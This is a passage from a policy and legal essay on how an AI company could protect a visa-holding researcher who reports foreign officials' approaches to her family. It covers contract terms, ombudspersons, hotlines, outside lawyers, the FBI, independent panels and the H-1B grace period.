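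For most researchers, the largest potential loss would be stock. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), citing the company's filing, reports that Anthropic had $23.7 billion of expense still to record for restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest over time. It also reports that the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, which gives an average of roughly $4.5 million each. The average is only a crude guide, since the $23.7 billion is an accounting cost and senior staff probably hold far more than an equal share. Even so, a year of salary may be the smaller part of what a researcher fears losing.

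Accelerated vesting would let Dana keep some or all of that stock if the company dismissed her without cause, but the clause has to follow the stock plan closely. Rao's 2026 stock units, for example, depend both on his staying employed and on a condition linked to the registration statement for the company's listing. If Dana's units had a similar second condition, a clause that removed only the employment requirement might give her nothing until that condition was met. Even vested shares may be hard to sell. Under the staged limits in Anthropic's filing, some eligible holders can transfer up to 10 percent of their shares from the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the annual results. In April 2026 the company also bought back about $4.66 billion of shares from selected holders, including current and former employees. Leaving Dana out of the next such offer could hurt her without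 changing her salary or title, so the contract should promise her the same chance to sell as her colleagues.

Dana's contract should also guarantee the basic payment without requiring her to give up her right to sue. Fifty-two of the former Pacific Bell managers lost their case because they had given up that right. The company could still offer her more in return for a release.

### Changing the terms later

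Changing an ordinary signed contract requires both sides' consent, even without a term that says so. But an at-will employer can easily get that consent by telling staff to sign new terms or leave. Under the just-cause clause, Dana's refusal to sign should not count as a reason for dismissal.

Dana might also give up her protection by accident when she accepts a stock grant. Companies often ask staff to accept new documents with each grant, and one of these may contain a clause that replaces all earlier agreements. To prevent this, the contract could provide that no later document changes the no-fault terms unless it mentions them by name, the company pays her something for the change, and she gets three weeks to consult a lawyer. It could also forbid any change between her report and the end of the two years.

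### Private hearings

Many employment contracts send disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. The hearing is closed, and a court will rarely overturn the result just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. If the company breaks its promise to Dana and loses in arbitration, her colleagues may never hear about it, so the breach would do little harm to the company's reputation.

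Dana might still choose arbitration. A lawsuit could put her father's name and the officials' questions into a public file, and it could take years. An arbitrator may also have wider powers than a judge. In a 1994 dispute between the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the California Supreme Court allowed arbitrators to grant remedies that a court could not have ordered, if those remedies were rationally connected to the contract and the breach. Union arbitrators often give people their jobs back. Dana's contract could expressly allow an arbitrator to do the same, although a judge might hesitate to enforce such an order against an unwilling company.

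Much of the secrecy is also optional. The contract could require the company to tell all staff, without naming anyone, whenever an arbitrator finds that it broke a no-fault promise. It could also leave Dana free to say what happened to her. There is some precedent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. Such clauses forbid people to criticise the company. A right to speak also exposes the company to public criticism without running into the rule on penalties. Dana may not want to use it while the officials still have her father's address.

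### When does a precaution become a punishment?

All these terms depend on knowing what counts as punishing Dana. The US Department of Energy has written rules for the same problem in nuclear weapons work. Its Human Reliability Program covers people with access to certain nuclear materials and explosives. A supervisor must immediately remove someone from those duties if there is good reason to doubt their reliability, including their "being subject to any circumstances" that suggest they are unreliable. An employee under foreign pressure could meet that description without doing anything wrong.

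Under the rules in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, temporary removal is "an interim, precautionary action". It is not a finding that the person is unfit, and it is "not, in itself, cause for loss of pay". The employee gets written notice within five business days. If officials decide that she is still reliable, they must reinstate her and explain their reasons in writing. Otherwise, the case goes to more senior officials, and a final decision against her must include reasons and options for review.

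Dana's company could copy much of this, but the rules set no maximum length for a temporary removal. Officials can extend one until the employee completes steps such as a medical assessment or treatment. A company that wanted to avoid a decision about Dana could keep extending her removal.

A contract could treat a restriction as a protective measure only if it passed five tests:

- **Time.** It lasts no more than 30 days, and the company can renew it to a total of 90 days in any 12 months. Without the total, the company could lift a restriction on a Friday and impose a new one on Monday.
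- **Written reasons.** Within five business days, Dana gets a letter that names the risk, the access she has lost and what would end the restriction. If the FBI has asked the company to keep something secret, it can leave that out of her copy but must show it to the reviewer.
- **Pay and vesting.** Her salary, stock and bonus continue as before, and her next performance review leaves out the restricted period.
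- **A comparable role.** She gets real work at her own level. The "different or inferior" test from the MacLaine case would be a good one to borrow.
- **Outside review.** Somebody who doesn't report to the head of security, such as an independent director or an outside lawyer, can end the restriction.

These tests leave out the company's motive, which Dana can't see. A well-meant restriction that lasted 91 days would fail, while one imposed out of spite might pass if it lasted 20 days on full pay. This is hard on a careful company, but the tests are easy to check, and even a spiteful company could do only limited damage in 20 days.

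### Ninety days of restricted access

Suppose Dana reports the visit on a Monday in March, under a contract with all these terms. The security team suspends her access to model weights that afternoon. By the next Monday, the company has told her in a letter that unknown officials have asked who her manager is. The letter also says that the company will restore her access once it has checked her devices, tried to identify the visitors and agreed with her what her father should say if they return. Meanwhile, she will study failures in a model the company has already released, a project she could have chosen anyway.

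After 30 days, her devices are clean, but the FBI hasn't replied to the company. The security team renews the restriction and tells her why. Her old team starts training the next model without her. She loses experience and credit that no contract term can give back, and this is probably the greatest harm she suffers for reporting.

In the third month, $100,000 of her stock vests on schedule. In her performance review, her manager rates only the work she did before March, as the contract requires. Around day 60 the reviewer, an outside lawyer, asks what the company is still waiting for. It is waiting for the FBI, which may never reply. He proposes that she get her access back in stages, with a colleague present at first.

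On day 90 the company can restore Dana's access, in which case she rejoins a team that is three months ahead of her, or offer her a permanent job away from the weights, which she may accept if it is a good one. Otherwise, the restriction becomes an adverse action. The company must then prove that it would have treated anyone else the same way, and Dana may resign for good reason. If she does, and severance is a year's pay and vesting, she leaves with $700,000.

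That might not be enough to stop the company. In the earlier example, it gained $4 million by keeping Dana permanently away from anything sensitive, so it might decide that paying was worth it. But the contract could still bring in reports, because the money changes Dana's decision. On the earlier figures, she would report only if the chance of punishment was below 5 percent. If she got back $700,000 of her $1 million loss, that limit would rise to about 17 percent.

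### The exceptions a company would want

A sensible company would insist on exceptions to these terms, but a careless exception could undo all of them. The most dangerous exception would let the company act whenever it "reasonably considers the employee a security risk". Dana's report is evidence that a foreign government is trying to reach her, so the exception would apply as soon as she made it. She doesn't need to accept any version of it, because the company can already restrict her access for 90 days and dismiss her for real misconduct.

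Companies have a better case for excluding false reports, since an employee could make up a foreign approach to gain two years of protection. But honest reports often contain mistakes. Dana's father may have misheard a name or taken a salesman for an official. An exception for concealment raises a similar problem. The company has to be able to dismiss an employee who hides a meeting with an intelligence officer, yet almost everyone hesitates before reporting, and many people leave out the embarrassing part the first time. Dana might well not mention at first how much her father told the visitors.

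It is harder for a contract to cover what an employee has already done for the officials. The no-fault promise doesn't forgive those acts, but an employee who has sent the officials a list of names will stay quiet if her report would be the only evidence against her. Prosecutors face the same problem with reluctant witnesses. They can promise not to use what a witness tells them, or any evidence it leads them to, and still prosecute if they have independent evidence. A company could make the same promise about small disclosures, such as names and job titles. It could hardly do so for a researcher who admitted handing over model weights, and Dana would probably not expect it to.

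The last exception is for legal orders, since a company cannot promise to break the law. This exception should cover only what an order requires the company to do. If an order bars Dana from seeing certain technology, the company must remove her access, but it can still pay her and look for other work she is allowed to do.

The table gives invented wording for each exception, in a form that would empty the promise and in a narrower one.

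| Exception | Too broad | Narrower |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | Any report that turns out to be inaccurate | A report that the company proves she knew was false |
| Concealment | Any failure to report promptly and in full | A deliberate lie in answer to a written question, if she doesn't correct it within 14 days |
| Earlier acts | Any breach of company policy that comes to light | Handing over weights or trade secrets, or any serious breach that the company proves without using her report |
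| Legal orders | Any request from a government | A binding written order, for as long as it lasts and only as far as it requires |
| Security risk | Any case in which the company considers her a risk | No exception; the rules on protective measures apply |

### Who would ask for such a contract?

Dana would have the most bargaining power while the company was trying to hire her. She might still not ask for protection against foreign pressure, because she would be telling the company that she expects some, and it may wonder why. Asking would be even more awkward for a current employee, because the security team would probably want to talk to her soon afterward.

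The company could remove this difficulty by putting the same terms in everyone's contract, including those of staff with no relatives abroad. Some people it would never have worried about would then get two years of protection after a report, but few employees would ever use the terms. If the company paid $700,000 to one reporter each year, that would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $130 per employee a year.

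## Can an ombudsperson or outside channel protect the reporter?

Dana's company may never offer her a contract like that, and she may still not want to start with her manager or the security team. An ombudsperson, a hotline, a lawyer or the FBI could each help her. Some can receive her report, so that the company or the government officially knows about the visit, and others can advise her. Almost nobody outside management can decide whether she keeps her job, though an employee could easily assume that a channel called independent has some say.

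### What an ombudsperson can do

Suppose the company has hired a retired mediator as its ombudsperson. The International Ombuds Association, a professional body, publishes standards for this work. *What Is an Organizational Ombuds* (Howard, 2022) summarizes them as independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. The mediator would report to the highest possible level of the company and stay outside the management chain. The company would pay him whether he was an employee or an outside contractor.

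Dana could tell the ombudsperson about the visit without opening a case. He could explain how the security team usually handles such reports, or help her decide what to say to it. The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026), which shows the existing standards alongside proposed new ones, also lets him raise a concern himself if he can hide who brought it. If five employees told him that officials had visited their parents, he could warn the head of security about the visits. The company would get much of the warning it wanted without learning whom to dismiss. This would not work if Dana were the only employee to report a visit, or if naming the country would identify her.

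Under the standards, the ombudsperson makes no business decisions, takes no part in disciplinary proceedings and does not advocate for anyone. He can refuse to speak to the security team even if Dana asks him to.

Telling an ombudsperson may not count as telling the company. The law often treats what a manager knows as something the employer knows (imputed notice). The International Ombuds Association's *An Overview of Ombuds Confidentiality* (2023) argues that this does not apply to a properly designed ombuds office, meaning one that is independent, has no power to make decisions and advertises itself as confidential. It cites American Bar Association standards and a large body of case law. Ombuds Blog's *IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice* (2026) reports that a final draft of the Association's revised standards, sent to members for comment in June 2026, makes the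 point more explicit.

As long as only the ombudsperson knows about the visit, nobody in management can punish Dana for it. But telling him doesn't count as reporting it, so Section 1102.5 probably doesn't protect her yet, and neither the 90-day presumption of retaliation nor any contract term that runs from the date of her report has started. If the security team hears about the March visit in June and asks why she kept quiet, she could say that she went to the ombudsperson the next morning, but she might struggle to prove it. He keeps no permanent records of confidential conversations, and existing standards treat anyone who uses the office as having agreed not to call him as a witness. She would do better to email a dated account to her own lawyer as well.

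The ombudsperson may break confidentiality if he thinks there is an imminent risk of serious harm. According to the Association's 2023 overview, some companies may count a risk to sensitive proprietary information, such as designs or formulas, as a risk of that kind. The overview also lists threats to national security, and past or planned crimes, among the things an ombudsperson may be unable to keep secret. An AI company could decide that a foreign ministry's interest in its researchers falls under any of these exceptions. So before Dana says anything else, she should ask him whether he would have to tell anyone that a foreign official had contacted an employee's family.

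The June draft would help Dana by requiring organisations to forbid retaliation against people who use the office. It would also stop a company from claiming to follow the standards while omitting some of them. But these are professional standards, and Dana could enforce them only if her company had written them into a binding policy or contract.

### Two lawsuits over one ombudsman's files

Courts have disagreed about whether an ombudsperson can refuse to give evidence, even in cases involving the same ombudsman. In 1988, Mary Kientzy, a security officer at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, went to Therese Clemente in the company's ombudsman office after a disciplinary committee decided to dismiss her. The company dismissed her anyway, and she sued for sex discrimination. She wanted Clemente to testify, partly because a committee member who had spoken to Clemente had since died.

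In *Kientzy v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1991), a federal magistrate judge in Missouri refused to make Clemente, the company's ombudsman, testify. He recognised a privilege, meaning a right to withhold evidence, because people had talked to her believing she would keep it confidential and the office could not work otherwise. Kientzy could still question the surviving committee members about the facts. The office could have done little for Kientzy because, according to a footnote, it had no authority to overturn a disciplinary committee's decision and had never got one reversed.

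Frank Carman, a manager whom the same company laid off in 1992, also asked for Clemente's notes, including any on layoffs in his division. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1997), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit rejected the privilege. The company had offered no evidence that ombudsmen settle disputes better than other methods. The court also thought that an employee deciding whether to confide in an ombudsman worries much less about a future lawsuit than about the ombudsman telling management, and a privilege does not prevent that.

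In both cases the employee wanted the files disclosed over the company's objection. Dana might be in the same position if she ever sued for retaliation. Suppose the head of security had asked the ombudsperson how to ease her out. The ombudsperson's notes, if he still had any, could win her case, and a privilege would keep them from her. But she would want the privilege if a prosecutor or her employer sought his account of what she had told him.

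Neither decision binds California's courts. The International Ombuds Association reports that a California appeal court protected an ombudsperson's mediation sessions in 1995 under the state constitution's right to privacy. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court put the burden back on whoever claims that protection. The Association warns that confidentiality isn't automatic even in California, so a careful ombudsperson would not promise Dana that no court will ever hear what she said.

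### Who reads a hotline report?

OpenAI's channels for staff to report misconduct include its Global Security Investigations team and an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line, but no ombudsperson. The hotline's web address belongs to a product of the same name from EQS, a compliance-software company, so EQS presumably supplies the software. EQS says the product stores the report but no internet address or device data, and that reporters can answer investigators' questions anonymously. OpenAI likewise says it cannot identify an anonymous reporter from metadata. Dana would have to trust both companies' claims.

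The software probably comes from outside, but the people who read the reports work for OpenAI. Its Compliance team manages the line and passes credible allegations to an investigation team, typically Compliance itself, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and reports to "the appropriate manager". If Dana gave her name, most of the people she was nervous about could learn it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that the rule requiring OpenAI to get a reporter's consent before sharing their identity appears only in the appendix for the European Union. AIWI also found no way to appeal an outcome.

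Anthropic uses NAVEX, another outside reporting platform, for its published policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, as AIWI explains. An employee can reach the platform from a personal device and log in again later to read replies. By default, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's published promise of anonymity covers only breaches of that policy, so it does not cover Dana's report. OpenAI's anonymous line would probably accept hers.

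SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks and to send the reporter monthly updates. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy doesn't promise monthly updates, though the company may send them in practice.

### Why Dana's report needs a name

Anonymity suits a report about somebody else. An employee who reports a supplier for sending false invoices can stay anonymous because investigators can check the invoices. But Dana is reporting her own situation, and if she leaves out whose father the officials visited, nobody can advise him or work out what the officials are likely to want next.

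If she includes the details, they give her away, even if the software hides her internet address. Suppose 40 people at the company come from her country, 15 of them train models, three of those have a father in that city, and only one of the three fathers lives alone. The security team could identify her from the staff directory and a few conversations.

A vaguer report, such as "Officials from this country are asking employees' relatives who their managers are," would still let the company warn everyone. But Dana would get none of the help that made reporting attractive to her. She would also find it hard to use the no-fault promise later, because she would have to show that the company knew the report was hers before she could show that it punished her for reporting. A manager who had only guessed would deny knowing.

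Someone in her position could make better use of the anonymous line by asking about terms before she gives her name. She could ask whether the policy covers a visit to a relative, whether she would keep her pay if the company suspended her access, and who would learn her name. If Compliance answered in writing, she could save the answer and then decide whether to identify herself. A specific reply that she relied on would probably be better evidence of a promise than a general statement in a policy. The company could prepare a standard answer so that whoever was on duty didn't have to improvise.

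### Hiding one report among many

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies how to protect informants when the guilty party can retaliate. Suppose a corrupt manager threatens to punish anyone who reports him. If inspectors come only after a complaint, he knows when they arrive that somebody reported him. The paper shows that head office should therefore sometimes investigate when nobody has complained. An inspection is then only weak evidence of a complaint, and a threat to punish people after every inspection deters reporting much less. The drawback is that some inspections are wasted.

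Chassang and other economists have also worked on a survey version. Suppose 500 employees answer the question "Has a foreign official contacted you or your family this year?", and ten truthfully answer yes. Before anyone sees the results, software picks 98 of the 490 "no" answers at random and changes them to "yes". The company sees 108 "yes" answers, subtracts 98, and knows that foreign officials have contacted ten employees or their families. But each "yes" has only about a 9 percent chance of being genuine.

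This doesn't fully fit Dana's case, because in the original problem whoever hears the report wants to protect the informant from somebody else, whereas Dana fears the company that hears it. An outsider would therefore have to change the answers before the company saw them. The company would then know how many people needed help but not which ones. But 98 people would have a false "yes" on file, and an investigator who didn't know how the survey worked could believe it. A nervous security team might also restrict all 108.

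The idea is better at hiding a report from people outside the security team. The company could invite ten randomly chosen employees a month, including people with no relatives abroad, to an hour-long conversation about travel and odd messages. Dana could make her report in one of those meetings. Her manager, her colleagues and anyone inside the company passing information to the officials would learn nothing from seeing her go in. If the officials asked her father whether she had spoken to her employer, he could truthfully say that the company talks to all sorts of people. The security team would know about her report, so Dana would still need the no-fault promise.

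### Advice from outside the company

Dana's own lawyer can promise more secrecy than anyone else on her list. A lawyer owes her a duty of confidentiality, and the law generally protects their conversations from disclosure in court. Exceptions include cases where she wants help to commit a crime, or where the lawyer believes disclosure is necessary to prevent someone's death. If she has already sent the officials a list of her team-mates, she should probably tell a lawyer before anyone else. The lawyer could also contact the company without naming her and ask how it would treat a client in her position.

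The company's lawyers can't protect the reporter, because they act for the company. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center's advice that employees should generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most people who report anything probably tell their employer first, so internal whistleblowers would make up most of these cases even if reporting internally were no riskier than going outside.

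An employer that wanted reports could pay for a few hours with a lawyer of the employee's choice. California's rules for lawyers allow someone else to pay if the client agrees in writing and the payer doesn't interfere. At a hypothetical $3,000 each, 14 consultations a year would cost $42,000. The money would have to go through a legal-benefits plan or something similar, because otherwise the company would see from the invoices who had consulted a lawyer.

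AIWI is a non-profit hosted by a German whistleblower organisation. It helps insiders at AI companies find free lawyers and grants for legal defence. Through its Third Opinion service, they can also put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. The service seems better suited to an engineer who wonders whether a safety test was adequate than to Dana, whose question is about her family. AIWI's staff are not her lawyers, so her conversations with them may have no legal protection. AIWI would help her most by referring her to a lawyer.

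The FBI takes reports from people in the United States whom foreign governments harass or intimidate, a practice it calls transnational repression. The FBI's examples include threats against relatives in the victim's home country. Dana can submit a tip online or by phone, and she doesn't have to be a citizen. A polite visit may not amount to transnational repression, but the bureau also investigates foreign spying and would probably want to hear about the visit.

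FBI agents can be discreet, but they can't promise an employee that nobody will find out. The bureau may share what she says with other agencies or warn her employer. If prosecutors charged someone, they might have to give the defence her statements. Lying to an agent is a federal crime, so an employee who is tempted to leave out an embarrassing part should see a lawyer first.

| Whom Dana could tell | What they can keep confidential | What may get out | Who pays | Can they stop a dismissal? |
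|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsperson | Her identity and what she said | Anything he treats as a serious risk, or that a court orders him to disclose | The company | No |
| Company hotline | Her identity, if she stays anonymous and leaves out telling details | The content, which company staff read | The company | No |
| Her own lawyer | Nearly everything | A threat to someone's life, or plans for a crime | Dana, unless the lawyer works free or the company funds it | No, but the lawyer can sue afterwards |
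| AIWI | What she tells it, as a matter of trust | Whatever a court could order it to disclose | AIWI or volunteer lawyers | No |
| FBI | Her name, in many cases | Information shared with other agencies, her employer or a defendant | The public | No |

### Giving an outsider the decision

The "no" in every row is a choice that American employers have made, and some other countries have chosen differently. In the Netherlands, an employer usually needs permission to dismiss an employee who doesn't agree to leave. It applies to a public agency if the reason is economic and to a court if the reason is personal, such as poor performance. In Germany, an employer generally needs a public office's consent to dismiss a severely disabled employee. Under these rules, the outside decision comes before the dismissal, while the employee still has a salary. They don't guarantee that she keeps her job. A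 Dutch court can also end a contract because the working relationship has broken down, and a company might say that about Dana.

American unions have won something similar after an employer has acted. In *Eastern Associated Coal Corp. v. Mine Workers* (2000), a company twice tried to dismiss a driver of heavy vehicles after he tested positive for marijuana. Both times an arbitrator reinstated him on conditions, which after the second test included about three months' suspension without pay and further drug testing. The US Supreme Court upheld the second decision, although the company argued that it endangered the public. Dana hasn't broken a safety rule, as the driver had, so letting an outsider overrule her employer's worries about risk would be a smaller step, but the driver was protected by a union contract.

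The White House accord of September 2026, signed by six companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't take that step. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The article doesn't mention the auditor or the committee having any say over who keeps a job. A company could include its procedure for reports of foreign pressure in its internal controls, and an auditor might notice that the company had ignored it, but by then Dana would have been gone for months. The accord is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

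A company could set up its own panel by contract. It is unlikely to let outsiders decide who may see its model weights, but the panel wouldn't need that power. The security team could keep control of Dana's access while the panel decided whether the company could dismiss her, and on what terms. Until the panel ruled, the company would keep paying her and her stock would keep vesting. Delay would then cost the company money, whereas a dismissed employee who sues usually bears that cost herself.

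If the panel could only order compensation, it would improve Dana's chance of proving a breach, because it could demand the company's records. But in the earlier example, easier proof was not enough unless the damages also rose. Removing Dana was worth $5 million to the company and would cost her about $1 million. If a veto meant the company needed her consent, it would have to offer her a sum between those amounts. That could be far more than a court would allow as liquidated damages because, like severance, it would be an agreed price and not a penalty. If a $50 million customer wanted her gone, the price could be higher still.

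The contract should make the panel members arbitrators, because arbitrators may have more power than a judge to reinstate the reporter. It should also require the company to keep paying her for as long as it defies them.

An arbitrator who hopes for more paid work from a company may be reluctant to rule against it, and Dana can't offer the same incentive because she will probably need a panel only once. Several AI companies could reduce this problem by funding one panel together, with staff helping to choose the members and no company able to remove them during a fixed term. A shared panel could also publish how many reporters each company had kept on, which would give employees an outside check on the company's own totals. Companies would have to weigh these benefits against a serious security risk, because the panel's files would identify researchers whom foreign states had already tried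 to reach, and the officials who visited Dana's father would want that information.

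## What does a visa holder lose if the promise fails?

A US citizen who loses her job at an AI company loses income and unvested stock, but she can stay in the country however long it takes to find another job. Dana would also lose her right to live in the US unless she found a new H-1B sponsor within about two months. If she didn't, she might have to return to the city where officials have been asking about her.

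### The first sixty days

If the company dismisses Dana on 1 June, it must tell US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides visa petitions, that she no longer works there. It must also offer to pay her reasonable travel costs to her last place of foreign residence. The travel rule is meant to protect workers, but for Dana it would cover only a return to the place she most wants to avoid.

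She doesn't have to leave the country immediately. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, losing the job does not by itself break the terms of her stay for up to 60 consecutive days, or until her approved stay ends if that is sooner. She can't work during this grace period, and she can use it only once per approved stay. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs USCIS, may shorten or refuse it.

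Dana's best hope is another sponsor. If a new employer files an H-1B petition for her by 31 July, she can generally start work as soon as USCIS receives it, as Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Eliminating 60-Day Grace Period For Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* explains. Before filing, the employer has to interview her and make an offer, and then the Department of Labor has to certify its wage commitments, which takes about a week. Interviewers will probably ask why she left her last job, and she may not want to tell them. She could instead apply to stay as a visitor, which would give her more time but no right to work. Otherwise she has to leave the country.

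DHS figures are a poor guide to a visa holder's chances of finding a new sponsor. PTI's *US Proposes New Rule To Scrap 60-Day Grace Period For H-1B Workers* (2026) reports that new employers petitioned for only 5.77 percent of the 328,758 workers who lost or changed jobs between fiscal years 2021 and 2025. That group includes people who moved by choice, most of whom must have had a new sponsor, so the count probably missed many petitions.

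### Coming back

If Dana leaves the United States, a new employer could petition to bring her back. She may not have to enter the visa lottery again if she has time left under the six-year limit on H-1B stays, because the government has already counted her against the annual H-1B limit (NDTV Profit, *US Begins Clearing H-1B Petitions Without $100,000 Fee*, 2026). But if the visa in her passport has expired, she needs an appointment at a US consulate. Since September 2025, the State Department has told applicants for temporary visas to apply in the country where they live or hold citizenship, which for Dana is probably her home country.

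The new employer might also face a $100,000 payment. President Trump introduced it in September 2025, mainly for new H-1B workers outside the United States. Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against it in June 2026, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reports, and in July an appeals court refused to suspend his order. Trump extended the measure to September 2027 anyway. On 30 September a California court also blocked agencies from enforcing it, and the government has appealed both rulings. Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* (2026) reports that USCIS has begun approving petitions without the payment.

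So an employer that hired Dana from abroad in late 2026 would not have to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee. But DHS intends to collect it if the courts lift their orders, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). A leading AI company could afford the fee for a good researcher, but a university might not. DHS has separately proposed a $103,265 fee for petitions that count against the annual limit. That fee is not in force and would probably not apply to someone the government has already counted.

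### If the grace period goes

On 11 September 2026 DHS proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period. The public had until 10 November to comment, and El Cronista's *Foreign workers who lose their jobs in the U.S* (2026) found no final rule after that date, so the grace period still applies. Under the proposal, Dana and any husband or child whose visa depended on hers would be out of status the day after her job ended.

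DHS argues that a work visa should last only as long as the work. It also wants to reduce its officers' workload, because more than 1.9 million filings since late 2017 may have required them to check whether the grace period applied. In *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, Shen (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that DHS never estimates how much work ending the grace period would save. Shen expects it to create more work, because dismissed workers would rush to apply for visitor status and USCIS would have to decide those applications before it could approve a new employer's petition.

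The proposal would also make deportation cases more likely. DHS accepts that it might send some dismissed workers a notice to appear, the document that starts a case. Manifest Law (2026), an immigration law firm, points to a footnote suggesting that an employer's withdrawal of its petition could trigger a notice. The company has to report Dana's departure whatever its motives, so even an honest letter to USCIS could start a case against her. Manifest Law's Jeff Joseph says immigration rules typically take more than a year to finish, and a court could block this one. But an employee who reports foreign pressure today has to consider the rules that might apply if the company dismisses her next year.

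### Other visas and green cards

A colleague on an O-1, the visa for people of "extraordinary ability", gets the same grace period and would lose it under the same proposal. The O-1 has no lottery and no six-year limit. But she can't start a new job until USCIS approves the new employer's petition, so she might spend several more weeks without pay.

An employee applying for a green card, which gives permanent residence, loses less the further along she is. If the company dismisses her early in the process, a new sponsor usually has to start again. Once 180 days have passed since USCIS approved the company's petition, she generally keeps her place in the queue even if the company withdraws the petition. Once her own final application has been pending for 180 days, she can generally move to a similar job and continue with that application.

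A pending application can let a visa holder stay after she loses her job, but it protects her less than it used to. Dickinson Wright's *Preventing Work Authorization Gaps* (2026) explains that a renewal request filed since 30 October 2025 generally no longer extends a work permit automatically, so some applicants have to stop working while they wait for the new card. Pabian Law (2026) warns that a pending application may not protect someone from immigration enforcement.

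Permanent residents can lose their jobs without losing the right to live or work in the country. A permanent resident dismissed after reporting foreign pressure would lose the same stock as Dana, and her father would be just as exposed, but she could spend a year looking for work.

### Paying someone who has no work

H-1B staff have one protection that their American colleagues lack. If the company suspends Dana's access and has no other work for her, it must still pay her. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #62I* (2016) requires employers to pay the required wage for unproductive time caused by job-related conditions, such as a lack of assigned work. The regulation, as Siskind Susser prints it, covers idle time "due to a decision by the employer", which plainly includes a security suspension.

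The company can't avoid the rule by calling the suspension unpaid leave. Reddy Neumann Brown, an immigration law firm, says such leave must be the worker's own choice. In a case that Howard & Howard describes, an employer, Rites, never gave an H-1B worker an assignment and never validly dismissed him. Both sides agreed that Rites owed him wages until September 2011, and they disputed only whether it owed them from October 2008 or January 2009.

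But the required wage is the higher of what the company pays similar staff and the going local rate, so it doesn't include Dana's stock. The rule also doesn't cover her colleague on an O-1, who would need a contract to be sure of any pay during a suspension.

It is less certain whether paid leave keeps Dana's visa status valid. The grace period starts when employment ends, which USCIS typically takes to be the last day for which the worker received a salary. An employee on full pay who expects to return to work should therefore still count as employed. The wage rule supports this, since it is written on the assumption that an H-1B employee can be idle.

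That rule covers what the company owes her, but DHS decides whether she has kept to the terms of her visa. USCIS approved her for a particular job, and after months at home an officer might ask whether the job still exists. The company might have to file an amended petition before moving her to very different work. So six weeks of paid leave is probably safe, but for 90 days, real research away from the model weights is safer than leave.

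Garden leave, when an employee stays on the payroll after being told to stop work for good, is the riskiest arrangement. Manifest Law notes that the DHS proposal doesn't define when employment ends for someone on garden leave or severance pay. If the grace period disappeared, a visa holder could be out of status for weeks while her company believed the paid leave was helping her.

### What the company can guarantee

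Besides continuing Dana's pay and vesting while it restricts her access, the company can promise her notice as well as severance if it later dismisses her. Severance paid on 1 June would not extend her time in the country, but three months' notice from that date, with real work to do, would delay the start of her grace period until the end of August.

The company can also promise to file Dana's visa extensions on time, to continue her green-card application while she works there, and not to withdraw an approved green-card petition if she leaves. But it can't promise that USCIS will approve anything. In September Trump ordered officials to consider an employer's recent or planned layoffs of US workers when they assess H-1B applications, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). A company that had just cut 200 jobs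 might want to keep Dana and still struggle to renew her visa.

The company could also pay for an immigration lawyer who acts only for Dana. The lawyer who handles a company's visa petitions often represents both the company and the employee, and might not be able to keep Dana's account of the visit from the company. Her own lawyer could also look into a green-card petition in her name, which US law allows for people of extraordinary ability and for some whose work serves the national interest. The company couldn't withdraw such a petition, so paying for one would be a good way to show Dana that it doesn't want her visa as leverage. If she was born in India or China, she might still wait years for the card.

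California law restricts some immigration-related retaliation by employers. Under section 244 of the Labor Code, an employer takes an adverse action if it reports, or threatens to report, the suspected immigration status of an employee or her family because she exercised a right under the code. Section 1019 forbids employers to retaliate against the use of such rights by contacting the immigration authorities, threatening to do so, or demanding unnecessary documents. The law presumes retaliation if the employer does any of these within 90 days of the employee using her rights, and a court can suspend the company's business licences.

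These laws would help Dana if a manager threatened to call the immigration authorities unless she kept quiet. They don't stop the company from truthfully telling USCIS that she has left, which federal rules require it to do. They also protect her only when she uses a legal right, and she may not have one here, since it is doubtful that section 1102.5 covers a report of a polite visit.

### Government protection for victims

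Nothing in US immigration law specifically protects a worker because foreign officials have visited her father. Dana could apply for asylum if she feared persecution at home, for example because the officials would treat her refusal to help as political opposition. She would normally have to apply within a year of arriving, though changed circumstances can excuse a late application. She would then have to wait before requesting a work permit. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that a February proposal would lengthen that wait from 180 days to 365.

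The U visa is for victims of certain crimes, including extortion and blackmail, who help investigators. The crime must have happened in the United States or broken US law. The government grants only 10,000 of these visas to victims each year, and the queue lasts for years. The S visa, for informants, is limited to 250 a year, and a law enforcement agency must request it. Officials can also agree not to deport someone for a time, but in June DHS proposed tighter limits on work permits for these people.

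A narrower option, the one-year work permit for "compelling circumstances", fits retaliation better, since USCIS has given employer retaliation as an example. It is open only to people with an approved green-card petition who are waiting in the queue for a green card, so Dana would need an approved petition first.

### What Dana stands to lose

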